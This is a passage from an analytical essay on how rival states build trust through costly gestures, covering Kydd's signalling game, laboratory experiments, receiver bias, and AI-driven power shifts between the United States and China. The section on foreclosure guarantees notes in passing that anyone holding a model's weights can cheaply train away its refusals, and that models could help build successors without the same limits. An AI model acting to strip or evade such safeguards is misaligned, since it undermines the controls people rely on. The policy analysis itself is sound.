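During these negotiations, Gorbachev was also changing the Soviet Union itself. Political scientists have recently extended Kydd's two-round game to ask whether such domestic policies can build trust between rivals. Their central idea is independence, meaning how little a state's payoff from a policy depends on what its rival does. Welfare reform is more independent than army cuts, because it brings much the same result whatever the rival does, while cutting the army hurts a state if its rival doesn't do the same. A free press falls in between, because a rival could exploit it to spread propaganda.

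Independence, written β, runs from 0 to 1 and applies only to the first round. At 0 the game is the same as before. At 1 a state's first-round payoff depends only on its own choice, as if its partner were certain to cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, a trustworthy state whose partner defects gets 2β − (1 − β) from cooperating and β from defecting. Cooperation is better when

3β − 1 > β, or β > 1/2.

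This number equals the trust threshold, and the general formulas also match. Independence can therefore substitute for trust, because a state whose payoff depends little on its partner's choice can act as though it expected cooperation, even when it expects none.

An exploitative state gives up the same amount as before by imitating a trustworthy one, so a gesture still needs a weight of at least 2t to deter it. The upper limit changes. A trustworthy state now cooperates when

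α[t + (1 − t)(2β − 1)] + 2t ≥ 0.

With trust of only 0.1, the separating window widens as follows.

| Independence (β) | Smallest weight that deters imitation | Largest weight a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.20 | No limit |

Even deeply distrustful states can therefore begin with a reform as bold as they like, provided it is independent enough, rather than with small, carefully measured gestures. This answers much of the realist objection that no government could judge how large a gesture to make when trust is low.

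### When domestic policy reveals foreign aims

A domestic reform reassures a rival only if the aims behind it are correlated with the state's foreign aims, so a rival learns nothing useful from a change in speed limits. Suppose that 80% of trustworthy states would carry out some liberal reform and that 20% of exploitative ones would. A rival that saw a 10% chance that the state was trustworthy would raise its estimate to 31% after seeing the reform.

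Trust of 0.31 is still below the threshold of 1/2, but it makes the next foreign gesture much easier. The window for an ordinary gesture with no independence now runs from about 0.62 to 1.6, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 before the reform. A state could therefore start the process with a domestic reform and finish it with an arms agreement.

The Soviet reforms fit this sequence fairly well. In December 1986 Gorbachev released Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, from internal exile. Soviet exit visas rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to about 80,000 in 1988. New laws permitted private enterprise in 1986, let state firms set output according to demand in 1987 and allowed cooperatives in 1988. Soviet leaders hoped that *glasnost*, their policy of openness, would reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and neither benefit depended much on the West. Several of these changes came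 before the INF Treaty, and Western officials said they mattered. On this view, the treaty, which Kydd treats as the first important signal, was a second stage.

The timing does not settle the question, because the test moratorium began before most of the reforms, and arms negotiations continued alongside them. Even a hostile Soviet government might have freed up the economy to rebuild its strength. The release of dissidents is better evidence of benign intent than the economic laws, because it did less to restore Soviet power.

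In 1961 South Korea moved first while the United States waited. Park Chung-hee took power in a military coup that May. He had once had Communist ties, and in an intelligence estimate, American analysts could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. Washington withheld its support while Park's government suppressed Communists, attacked corruption and began modernising the economy. Late that year President Kennedy received Park at the White House, and South Korea later sent soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam.

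In the model, a state can make this kind of one-sided opening when it has an independent policy available and its partner does not. The United States had reason to wait, because recognition and aid would have embarrassed it if Park had turned out to be a Communist. Park could expect domestic benefits from his policies even if Washington gave him nothing at first. The state that moves first must already trust its partner enough to cooperate later, because it learns nothing about the partner from the opening round. But if its trust is too high, an exploitative government in its place would also find the gesture worth faking.

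The South Korean case also shows that a reassuring policy need not be liberal. The United States wanted an anti-Communist ally, and a secret Communist would have had much to lose by crushing other Communists. The crackdown was therefore good evidence of which side Park was on in the Cold War, though not of how he would treat his own people. His policies may have been less independent than this account suggests, because his government needed American aid and knew what Washington wanted to see.

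Members of a joint AI lab could look for similar gestures. A government might require outside audits of its country's AI developers, which would make systems at home safer even if its partners did nothing. But a government planning sabotage abroad would probably want safe systems at home too, so such a law would not be strong evidence of benign intent on its own.

### Choosing the size and timing of each step

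The first step should be small enough that the state will not be seriously harmed if the rival ignores it, unless independence or safeguards make a larger one safe. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an early paper on the strategy, also rules out steps too large for the rival to reciprocate. A government that can manage only a trivial step should still take it if doing so may start an exchange, but should not treat a friendly reply as proof of the rival's good faith.

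How long to wait depends on what the rival has to do. Khrushchev needed five days to stop building bombers, but a government that must consult allies or persuade a legislature may need a year. A partial or hostile reply during the wait need not end the effort. *When Trust Backfires* describes repeated prisoner's dilemma games in which people with low initial trust were more tolerant of early defections than people with high trust. In other experiments, where a partner sometimes behaved less cooperatively than it intended, generous responses preserved trust better than strict tit-for-tat.

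Each unanswered gesture is still evidence that the other state is untrustworthy, so it lowers the value of trying again. Suppose A's trust in B is 1/3, a trustworthy B would answer any given gesture half the time, and an exploitative B would never answer. A's trust falls to 1/5 after one silence, 1/9 after two and 1/17 after three. If winning over a trustworthy partner is worth 2, the first gesture has an expected benefit of 0.33, the second 0.20, the third 0.11 and the fourth 0.06. If each gesture costs 0.1, A should try three times and stop. Halving the cost to 0.05 justifies only one more attempt.

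Osgood's case for persistence rests on a different assumption, that each gesture makes a reply to the next more likely. Suppose a trustworthy B would answer the first gesture 25% of the time, the second 50% and the third 75%. The expected benefits are then 0.17, 0.27 and 0.24. If each gesture costs 0.2, the first is not worth making on its own, but a series of up to three has an expected net gain of about 0.06. A fourth would bring only 0.07, less than its cost. A government that gives up after one silence may therefore waste its first gesture, but even on this more hopeful assumption it should eventually stop.

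A state should stop sooner if the rival uses a concession to gain an advantage, or if the next step would leave it unable to defend itself. It can often leave earlier steps in place, since cancelling a harmless one would only give the rival a new grievance. It can also try a different kind of gesture, or wait until a new leader or a crisis has changed the rival's calculations. President Reagan never joined the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, but he signed the INF Treaty less than ten months after the moratorium ended.

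## How the other side reads a gesture

A gesture builds trust only if the government that receives it draws the right conclusion. The states in Kydd's game always do, because they update their trust by Bayes' rule. Real officials may overlook a costly act, explain it away or disagree about what it means.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each, they collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired players at random, told each player their own type, and told both the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first round had a stakes weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

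The payoffs were the same as those used so far, but rescaled so that the top prize in the main round was $1, which leaves the separating window unchanged. Between the rounds, each player saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent bonus, and said how confident they were in the guess.

Kydd's central prediction held. Trustworthy pairs cooperated in the main round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate, and much less often when those stakes had a weight of 0.2 or 2. In the first round, trustworthy players cooperated about equally often at weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that, while exploitative players cooperated far less at 0.4 than at 0.2. As a result, trustworthy players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

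Those shares roughly indicate how strong a gesture was as evidence. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were trustworthy. Trustworthy players were then at most 1.5 times as likely as exploitative ones to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. The low-stakes gesture would raise an observer's trust from 1/3 to at most 0.43, which is still below the threshold of 1/2. The high-stakes gesture would raise it to about 0.74, but trustworthy players were often unwilling to make that gesture. Players' stated trust rose more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher, which shows that they noticed the difference.

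Trustworthy pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. It predicts that they will always cooperate in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Across all levels of trust, they did so just over 40% of the time at the best weight, 0.6. When trust was 2/3, the best rate was 54%, at a weight of 1. When trust was 1/3, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at weights from 0.4 to 1. A pair fails if either player defects, so individuals were less suspicious than these figures suggest. If the two players chose independently, a 54% rate for pairs would mean that each player cooperated about 73% of the time.

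Many of the defections were mistakes. Yoder and Haynes used people's actual play to work out when a trustworthy player would have gained by cooperating in the first round. Under those conditions, trustworthy players still defected 43% of the time. With trust of 2/3 and a weight of 0.6, for example, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 after cooperating and $0.65 after defecting. Some players may have disliked risk, but the defectors were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, defectors raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. Defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, and cooperators 79%.

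Cooperation was also informative where the model predicts it should not be. With trust of 2/3, exploitative players should have copied the gesture at every weight below 1.33, yet even at those weights, players who cooperated were more likely to be trustworthy when the stakes were higher. The general suspicion may explain this. If trustworthy partners cooperate in the main round only 60% of the time, imitation yields 1.2t instead of 2t, and the smallest weight that deters it falls from 1.33 to 0.8. Excessive caution therefore considerably reduced cooperation between trustworthy players, but it probably also made deception less rewarding.

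### From students to governments

The pattern Kydd predicted appeared among students, and Yoder and Haynes argue that it probably holds for officials too. If students reason less well about strategy than officials do, their errors should have obscured the pattern. The same argument weakens Yoder and Haynes's finding about the amount of cooperation, because experienced officials might come closer to the theory than students did. In earlier research, military officers and students differed in their choices and in how they gathered information. But that research used realistic written scenarios, and an abstract game probably leaves less room for such differences. Play did not change much during a session, so confusion and boredom are unlikely to explain the shortfall.

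The known probabilities are a bigger obstacle to applying the results. Each player knew exactly how likely the partner was to be trustworthy, what each type stood to earn and what the partner had just done. A government has to estimate all of this, so it can make errors that the players could not. But the players could not talk, had no history with their partners and could not repeat a gesture that had failed. Some of these differences would make reassurance harder for governments and others would make it easier, so the success rates of 40% and 54% are poor forecasts of how often governments would reassure each other.

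The comparisons between conditions are more likely to apply outside the experiment. In preliminary trials with trust of 1/3, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the theory implied, which suggests that honest but nervous players drop out sooner than they should. Members of a joint AI lab calculating the ideal size of a pilot project might therefore aim for the lower part of the window.

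Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. Many players took sensible risks, while others assumed close to the worst. If officials vary in the same way, whether a gesture succeeds depends partly on which official judges it.

### Receivers who see what they expect

The players in that experiment had no earlier opinion of their partners, but officials and voters usually have one of a rival state, and it affects how they interpret a concession. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.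 Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and dismiss information that does not.

A wider gap between doves' and hawks' trust in the other state after one gesture does not prove bias. Suppose a dove's trust is 0.5 and a hawk's is 0.1, and both think trustworthy states are four times as likely as exploitative ones to make the gesture. The dove's trust then rises by 30 points and the hawk's by only 21, although both have followed Bayes' rule with the same estimate of that likelihood. A second hawk, by contrast, insists that trustworthy states are only 1.5 times as likely to make the gesture.

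| Gestures seen | Dove's trust | First hawk's trust | Second hawk's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

After one gesture, the two hawks' views are still fairly close to each other and far from the dove's. By the third, the first hawk nearly agrees with the dove, while the second is still far below the threshold. The calculation treats each gesture as independent evidence, so views would converge more slowly if the gestures were small and similar.

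The second hawk may be right, since an exploitative state might well find the gesture easy to make. But that judgment is biased if the hawk reaches it because the alternative is unwelcome. Such bias is hard to detect from outside, and the hawk may not be aware of it. It is also unclear how far surveys of the public apply to officials, who have better information but have often staked their careers on a view of the rival.

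### What leaders and intelligence services look at

People in the same government may also look at different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions before the Second World War, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

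Theories of costly signalling predict that officials will focus on acts that involve sacrifice or a binding commitment, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, or on large changes in armaments. Yarhi-Milo found that her cases better fit an account in which leaders rely on their own theories and expectations and give great weight to vivid information, especially personal impressions of the other side's leaders, even when providing it required no sacrifice. Intelligence services put more weight on military inventories, because they spend much of their time counting weapons and know that work best.

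A leader's theories determine what he or she counts as evidence. A leader who believes governments start wars to distract their people from trouble at home will see riots in a rival's cities as a warning, while a colleague who doubts this will ignore them. A leader who already distrusts the rival can dismiss a real concession as a trick, or as something the rival's economy or domestic politics required.

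The evidence that catches a leader's attention can be slight. In March 1972, during the talks that led to the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, President Nixon's chief negotiator told him that the Soviet delegates were drinking less and working more normal hours. A delegation that intended to cheat could have behaved the same way. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) retells this conversation to show how hard it can be to say what counts as a signal.

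A withdrawal of tanks may impress the other side's analysts but not its president, while a friendly summit may do the opposite. A state that wants to be believed probably needs to persuade both. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask whose assessments were correct, so her findings are no reason for leaders to simply defer to their analysts.

Bowen argues that policymakers instead look at whether the other side's leaders have put their own political positions at risk. A leader does this by making a concession that hurts a powerful group at home, such as the military. Bowen examines nine cases of Soviet reassurance between 1955 and 1988 and judges that the United States misread four, including a troop cut in 1956, and correctly read five, including troop cuts in 1960 and 1988. He chose the cases to test his theory, so four in nine is not an estimate of how often governments misread such gestures.

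Political risk to the leader is worth looking for because it helps distinguish a leader who wants lasting change from one who is harming the nation to gain time. It is weaker evidence if the generals are part of the deception, since they would then have no reason to punish the leader for it.

### When officials agree but the reply is weak

The sender also has to interpret the receiver's reply, and a poor reply need not mean that the gesture failed to convince. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, pointed out that most models treat a state as a single person, when several people or institutions can block a change of policy and may differ in what they believe about the other state or in what they want. He expects a steady run of costly signals to settle disagreements about the other state, much as the dove and the first hawk converge in the table. But the signals can't settle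 disagreements about what people want, because a foreign concession doesn't change who at home will lose from the response.

Walsh's evidence is the American reaction to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions. By 1990 the Soviet Union had let non-Communist governments take power in eastern Europe and had promised to withdraw most of its troops from the region. American hawks and doves had begun with different levels of trust, but most policymakers now thought the Soviet Union was far less of a threat. He also cites similar findings by Kydd, who sampled opinion from the liberal left to Reagan and his secretary of state. Early Soviet proposals, such as the halt to nuclear testing, had changed few minds, but the later, costlier acts changed most.

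This is some reason to think the polarisation in the Iran surveys need not last. But the Soviet acts were numerous, public and spread over several years, and the people judging them were mostly professionals. There is less reason to expect the same effect from a single agreement whose terms few voters have read.

Agreement about Soviet intentions led to a strong American response on security. The administration of President George H. W. Bush wanted a united Germany inside NATO and tried to make this less alarming to Moscow. At its urging, NATO invited eastern European states to send permanent representatives, gave up its doctrine of forward defence and described nuclear weapons as a last resort. Leading Democrats in Congress did not seriously object.

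Economic aid went differently. Bush's secretary of state and national security adviser wanted generous help for Poland and Hungary, but his treasury secretary and budget office resisted, and Bush gave more weight to the budget deficit. In September 1989 a Senate committee approved $1.2 billion over three years for the two countries, more than the administration wanted. The European Community and its members accounted for 74% of the aid committed to eastern Europe in 1990 and 1991, and the United States for less than 8%. In July 1990 Bush declined a proposal by the German and French leaders to consider a Soviet request for $15–20 billion.

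Some of this caution reflected doubts about Moscow. Officials questioned whether Gorbachev was serious about economic reform and feared a crackdown on the independence movements in the Baltic republics. But Poland and Hungary, where those doubts hardly applied, also received little aid. The American deficit also limited the aid budget, so an observer in Moscow who took the budget's size as a measure of American trust would have been partly mistaken.

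In the previous section's example, a state with trust of 1/3 expected a trustworthy partner to reply to a gesture half the time, and one silence lowered its trust to 0.20. If domestic opponents blocked half of those replies, a trustworthy partner would reply only a quarter of the time, and a silence would lower trust only to about 0.27. A government should therefore find out who in the other capital could have stopped a reply before it gives up on a partner.

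### Restraint or indifference

Even an unbiased receiver may not know what a concession shows about the state that made it. That state may be restrained in general, or it may never have cared much about what it gave up. Yoder calls this problem issue ambiguity. Kydd suggested that a trade treaty could serve as the first round and a security treaty as the second, which works only if a state has similar aims on both issues. Yoder objects that two states' aims can be compatible on one issue but not on another, and that the receiver usually does not know how much each issue matters to the sender.

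Suppose that A's trust in B is 0.3 and B gives up a claim to some islands. Trustworthy states would do this 80% of the time, and exploitative states that wanted the islands 20% of the time. The gesture would then raise A's trust to 0.63, as in the first section's example. But suppose half of all exploitative states care nothing for the islands and would give them up as readily as a trustworthy state. Exploitative states as a group then make the concession 50% of the time, and A's trust rises only to

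0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41.

A's trust stays below the threshold because A does not know how much B wanted the islands. Similarly, a member of a joint AI lab that waived its right to sell the finished model might be showing good faith, or might be interested only in military uses.

Yoder develops the argument mainly through hostile acts, which raise the same doubt. China's push for control in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States has a large stake in the shipping lanes but little in the resources or China's national identity. A state with wide ambitions has reason to name a motive the receiver can accept, as Nazi Germany did when it said it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans.

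Sometimes a state's quarrels with another are only about the issues in dispute. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans. Once these were settled in America's favor, the two countries' aims on larger questions proved mostly compatible. A British official who had read the disputes as a sign of general American hostility would have been wrong.

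A state's statements from before it began trying to reassure are often a better guide to its priorities than its current ones. Yoder notes that a state bargaining with a known opponent has reason to be honest about which issues it values most, because it wants to win concessions on those issues rather than on minor ones. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. If B bargained hard for the islands for twenty years and accepted losses elsewhere to keep its claim alive, giving them up is strong evidence of benign intent. If B first mentioned the islands last spring, it may have invented the claim so that it could give it up. States do exaggerate in bargaining, but exaggerating about every issue at once is harder.

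### Checks for a receiver

The studies above did not test ways of correcting these errors, but they suggest some. Before the other state acts, a government can write down which acts would change its assessment and by how much. For each act, it can estimate how often a trustworthy state and an exploitative state would do it. Officials who have recorded estimates of 80% and 20%, respectively, will find it harder to claim afterwards that the act meant nothing.

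Written estimates also expose a common inconsistency, in which an official says that withdrawing the troops would prove nothing but that keeping them there proves hostility. With the first section's figures, seeing the gesture raises trust from 0.3 to 0.63, and not seeing it lowers trust to 0.10. The chances of those results are 38% and 62%, so their weighted average is the original 0.3. The average must equal the starting level for any consistent set of estimates, so if keeping the troops there lowers trust, withdrawing them must raise it.

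The list may leak, and an exploitative state could then perform the acts on it. A leak does little harm if the list is good, because an exploitative state would lose too much by performing those acts, even if it knew they would be believed. The estimates behind the list need revising when circumstances change, for instance if the other state runs short of money.

The estimate of how likely an exploitative state would be to make the same gesture deserves the most work, because wishful and fearful officials both tend to skip it. One method is to have a few analysts plan as if they were running an exploitative government in the other state's position, with its budget, neighbours and domestic rivals. The gesture is weak evidence of benign intent if their plan includes it, and stronger evidence if they would have given up less or given up something else. The analysts can also test the hawkish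 claim that the rival acted only because it was poor, by checking whether an equally poor exploitative state would have made the same cuts. They should also ask how much the other state wanted what it gave up.

Finally, analysts who start with different levels of trust should make separate estimates before they meet and before they learn what their leader thinks. At least one of them should be someone who has not met the other side's leaders. Each should report a starting level of trust and the two percentages for the gesture, because a single final verdict hides the source of any disagreement. The second hawk and the dove disagree about how tempting the gesture was to an exploitative state, and more intelligence about that state's incentives might resolve this. The first hawk and the dove agree about the gesture and differ only in their starting trust. After one gesture the first hawk's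 trust is 0.31 and the dove's is 0.80, so they will recommend opposite policies. But both can see in advance that a second, equally informative gesture would raise the hawk's trust to 0.64, which is over the threshold, so the government knows what to ask the other state for.

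## When AI may shift the balance of power

In the examples so far, each state's strength stays the same between its first gesture and the main round. A power shift is a change in relative strength that frees a state from constraints on its present behaviour. If a state expects one in its favour, its good conduct is weaker evidence of benign intent, because an exploitative state would also behave well until it had grown stronger. Advanced AI might cause an unusually large and rapid power shift.

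### Why an exploitative state would wait

Yoder, who has modelled rising powers alone and with Kyle Haynes, starts from the position of a declining state. That state can accommodate a rising state or try to hold it back, which harms both. It needs to learn the rising state's aims while it is still strong enough to act on them, but the rising state's early conduct reveals the least about those aims. Even an exploitative state has reason to cooperate while it is weak. Seizing something early may provoke opposition that ends its rise, but if it cooperates, the declining state may leave it alone, and it can take more later at less risk.

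A small change to Kydd's two-round game shows how much harm this does. Suppose that a power shift before the main round multiplies an exploitative state's gain from cheating there by g, from 2 to 2g. It then declines to imitate a trustworthy state only if the first gesture has a weight of at least 2gt, instead of 2t. A trustworthy state does not want to cheat, so the most it will risk is still 2t / (1 − 2t). When trust is below 1/2, no gesture separates the types once g exceeds

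1 / (1 − 2t).

Kydd concludes that some gesture works however low trust is, but this depends on a fairly stable balance of power. With trust of 1/3, the conclusion fails when the gain from cheating more than triples. With trust of 0.1, an increase of just over 25% is enough.

Yoder's example is China after the Cold War. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the existing international order. But its economy was growing fast, and cooperation with American-led institutions helped it avoid containment, so even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated. American observers knew this and remained unsure about its aims. The United States hedged but did not start a preventive war.

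A declining state's intentions are easier to judge, because it has already shown how it behaves at the height of its power. By this reasoning, China could judge the United States by its conduct in the years when no other state rivaled it. But a large lead in AI might make the United States stronger than it has ever been, and its past conduct would be a poor guide to how it would use that power.

### When good conduct is still informative

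Suppose an exploitative state can seize a prize worth 1 now, provoking opposition that ends its rise, or wait and seize one worth 4 later. It will wait if it sees more than a 25% chance of rising unopposed. A greedier state that valued the immediate prize at 3 would wait only if it saw more than a 75% chance. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal themselves early, even though this means giving up future power. Years of restraint therefore help to rule out the greediest states, but not patient ones with more limited ambitions.

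The rising state may also doubt that good behaviour will earn it anything. Haynes and Yoder have modelled reassurance when each side is unsure of the other's aims. If a rising state sees an 80% chance that its rival will oppose it however it behaves, waiting offers at most a 20% chance of an unopposed rise, so an exploitative state would take the smaller gains available now. Restraint in this position is better evidence of good faith. A declining state may therefore learn more about its rival's aims by hedging than by promising accommodation, although a trustworthy rival may take the hedge as hostility.

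A state's behaviour is also better evidence of its aims where it is already free to do as it likes. If a rising state could bully a small neighbour without provoking anyone stronger, it has no need to wait until it is stronger itself, so leaving the neighbour alone is some evidence that its aims are benign.

These conditions affect how many exploitative states would reveal themselves. If half of them would act now, good conduct raises trust from 0.3 to 0.46, but if only a tenth would, trust rises only to 0.32. The second case probably fits AI better, because an exploitative government that expects powerful AI within three years has to behave well only until then.

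### Decisive advantage and changing governments

Patell and Guest consider the extreme case in which the United States alone develops AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every important contest with other states indefinitely. They ask how it could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use this advantage to threaten their survival. Such reassurance is meant to protect the United States, since a rival that expected to lose its independence might attack first. They do not claim that restraint is the best way to prevent such a war, and they leave aside alternatives such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities.

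Companies, not the government, are developing the most advanced AI in the United States. But Patell and Guest argue that the government could buy the companies' systems or become more closely involved with them, and that rivals may assume close ties even where there are none. When DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated it as evidence of American state power.

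Patell and Guest distinguish two obstacles to reassurance. The power shift problem is that a state's conduct under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would act without them, and that penalties that seem large today may seem small to a much richer and stronger country. The type shift problem is that a trustworthy government may become exploitative, either because voters replace its leaders or because the leaders change their minds as domination becomes feasible.

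The paper's appendix includes a simple model of the type shift problem, in which a trustworthy government may later give way to an exploitative one. Suppose that the rival would lose 1 unit from a preventive war and 5 from domination by the United States. The rival then does better by attacking if it sees more than a 1 in 5 chance that the American government will turn exploitative before the United States gains the advantage, even if it is certain that today's government is trustworthy. A gesture that reveals only the present government's character cannot remove this danger. A penalty large enough to restrain an exploitative government would also restrain an exploitative successor, provided that the successor could not escape it.

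### Why spending money fails

Suppose that the United States would also lose 1 from a war, and that an exploitative American government would value domination at 5. A trustworthy government would accept a sunk cost of up to 1 to convince its rival not to attack. An exploitative government would accept up to 6, because it would avoid the war and also gain the chance to dominate. Any sunk cost too high for the exploitative government would therefore be too high for the trustworthy one. This reverses the earlier example of an entry fee, in which the trustworthy state had more to gain from being trusted.

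Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types in their model if both value a peaceful future equally. If a trustworthy government valued peaceful cooperation at 8, it would accept a sunk cost of up to 9, and any between 6 and 9 would separate them. But a rival would probably struggle to estimate either limit closely enough to rely on such a signal.

Installment costs that fall equally on both types of government fail for the same reason. Inspections could still work, because they are a greater burden on a government with something to hide.

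Tying hands is more promising in theory, since a penalty of at least 5 for domination would restrain even an exploitative government. But, as noted earlier, voters might not punish a broken promise, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because even a dominant country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but they doubt it would be enough.

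Patell and Guest also propose measures the United States could begin soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over the use of force. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest regard each measure as weak alone but hope that several together would reassure a rival.

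### What escrow could add

Under an escrow arrangement, a form of reducible cost, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked a rival. In the example above, the assets would have to be worth at least 5 to an exploitative government when it decided whether to dominate.

AI could make the deposit less valuable to the United States. If the country became ten times richer and judged the deposit by its share of national wealth, the deposit would feel a tenth as large as it does today. The United States could add to it as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But any government seems unlikely to hand over a deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from world domination.

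A deposit also stops working once its owner gets it back, so an exploitative government could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to deposit AI chips. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely, so that it would never need them back. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit a fixed number of years after American AI passed an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

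A state with a decisive advantage might use force to take back the chips it had deposited abroad. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, which is harder. The arrangement would still fail if the United States had secretly built enough chips at home to do without those abroad.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The switch would work without any vote, but a false alarm, including one forged by an enemy, could disarm an innocent country.

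### Removing the option to dominate

The strongest assurance would make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It could involve AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that have them but refuse to use them no matter who gives the order.

Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also have to confirm that every advanced system it knows about is safe in this sense, and that there are no others. Patell and Guest take these two requirements from work on verification by Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues. For the first, inspectors would have to know that nobody had altered a model since they tested it, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train away its refusals. The tools CSET proposes to account for AI chips would help with the second by making it harder to hide a data centre. Both kinds of check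 could expose commercial and military secrets.

Even a model that refused to design weapons could help with ordinary science that later led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each model might assist only with successors that keep the guarantee. This would be very difficult to sustain over many generations, and dangerous if the original limits turned out to be mistaken, because nobody could easily correct them.

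A narrower guarantee would cover particular weapons. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have an incentive to make it register a false attack, while enemies would want to hide real attacks from it. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border only has to determine its location, which is simpler than detecting an attack. But such limits reassure a rival only if they cover most of the arsenal and the owner cannot secretly build replacements.

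### How doubt makes restraint easier

In the example so far, the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments will doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. That chance is the probability that the United States gains the advantage multiplied by the probability that it would abuse it.

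| Chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage | Trust needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.20 |
| 20% or less | None |

Modest gestures could therefore be enough to reassure a rival that thinks the advantage is unlikely. The rival would also be easier to reassure if it expected the American lead to last only a few years, since guarantees would have to hold only that long. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment to restraint would be difficult in the extreme case but much more feasible when there is realistic doubt about the advantage.

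This conclusion applies only to preventing war. A rival with trust of 0.20 might decide not to attack but still spy, race to build its own system, or refuse to join a shared project. The 20% limit also depends on how bad the rival thinks war and domination would be. A rival that considered domination a hundred times worse than war would attack at a 1% chance of domination, while one that expected nuclear war to be almost as bad as domination would accept a much higher chance before attacking.

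Doubt that AI could give a state a decisive advantage may also fade as AI improves. Some of the proposed assurances could speed this up. Patell and Guest acknowledge that rules for secret AI weapons could do so, because a government that restricts such weapons suggests that it expects to have them. The best time to start offering assurances is probably early, while rivals are still unsure, though governments will then see less reason to offer elaborate ones.

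### American and Chinese gestures from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China each have reason to fear that AI will make the other a rising power. Their gestures towards each other have so far been modest. In November 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 they agreed to resume talks on AI.

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Days later, after a summit at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a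 channel for communicating about such incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

Both governments had recent reason to worry about accidents. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. Neither government has publicly linked this incident to the new channel.

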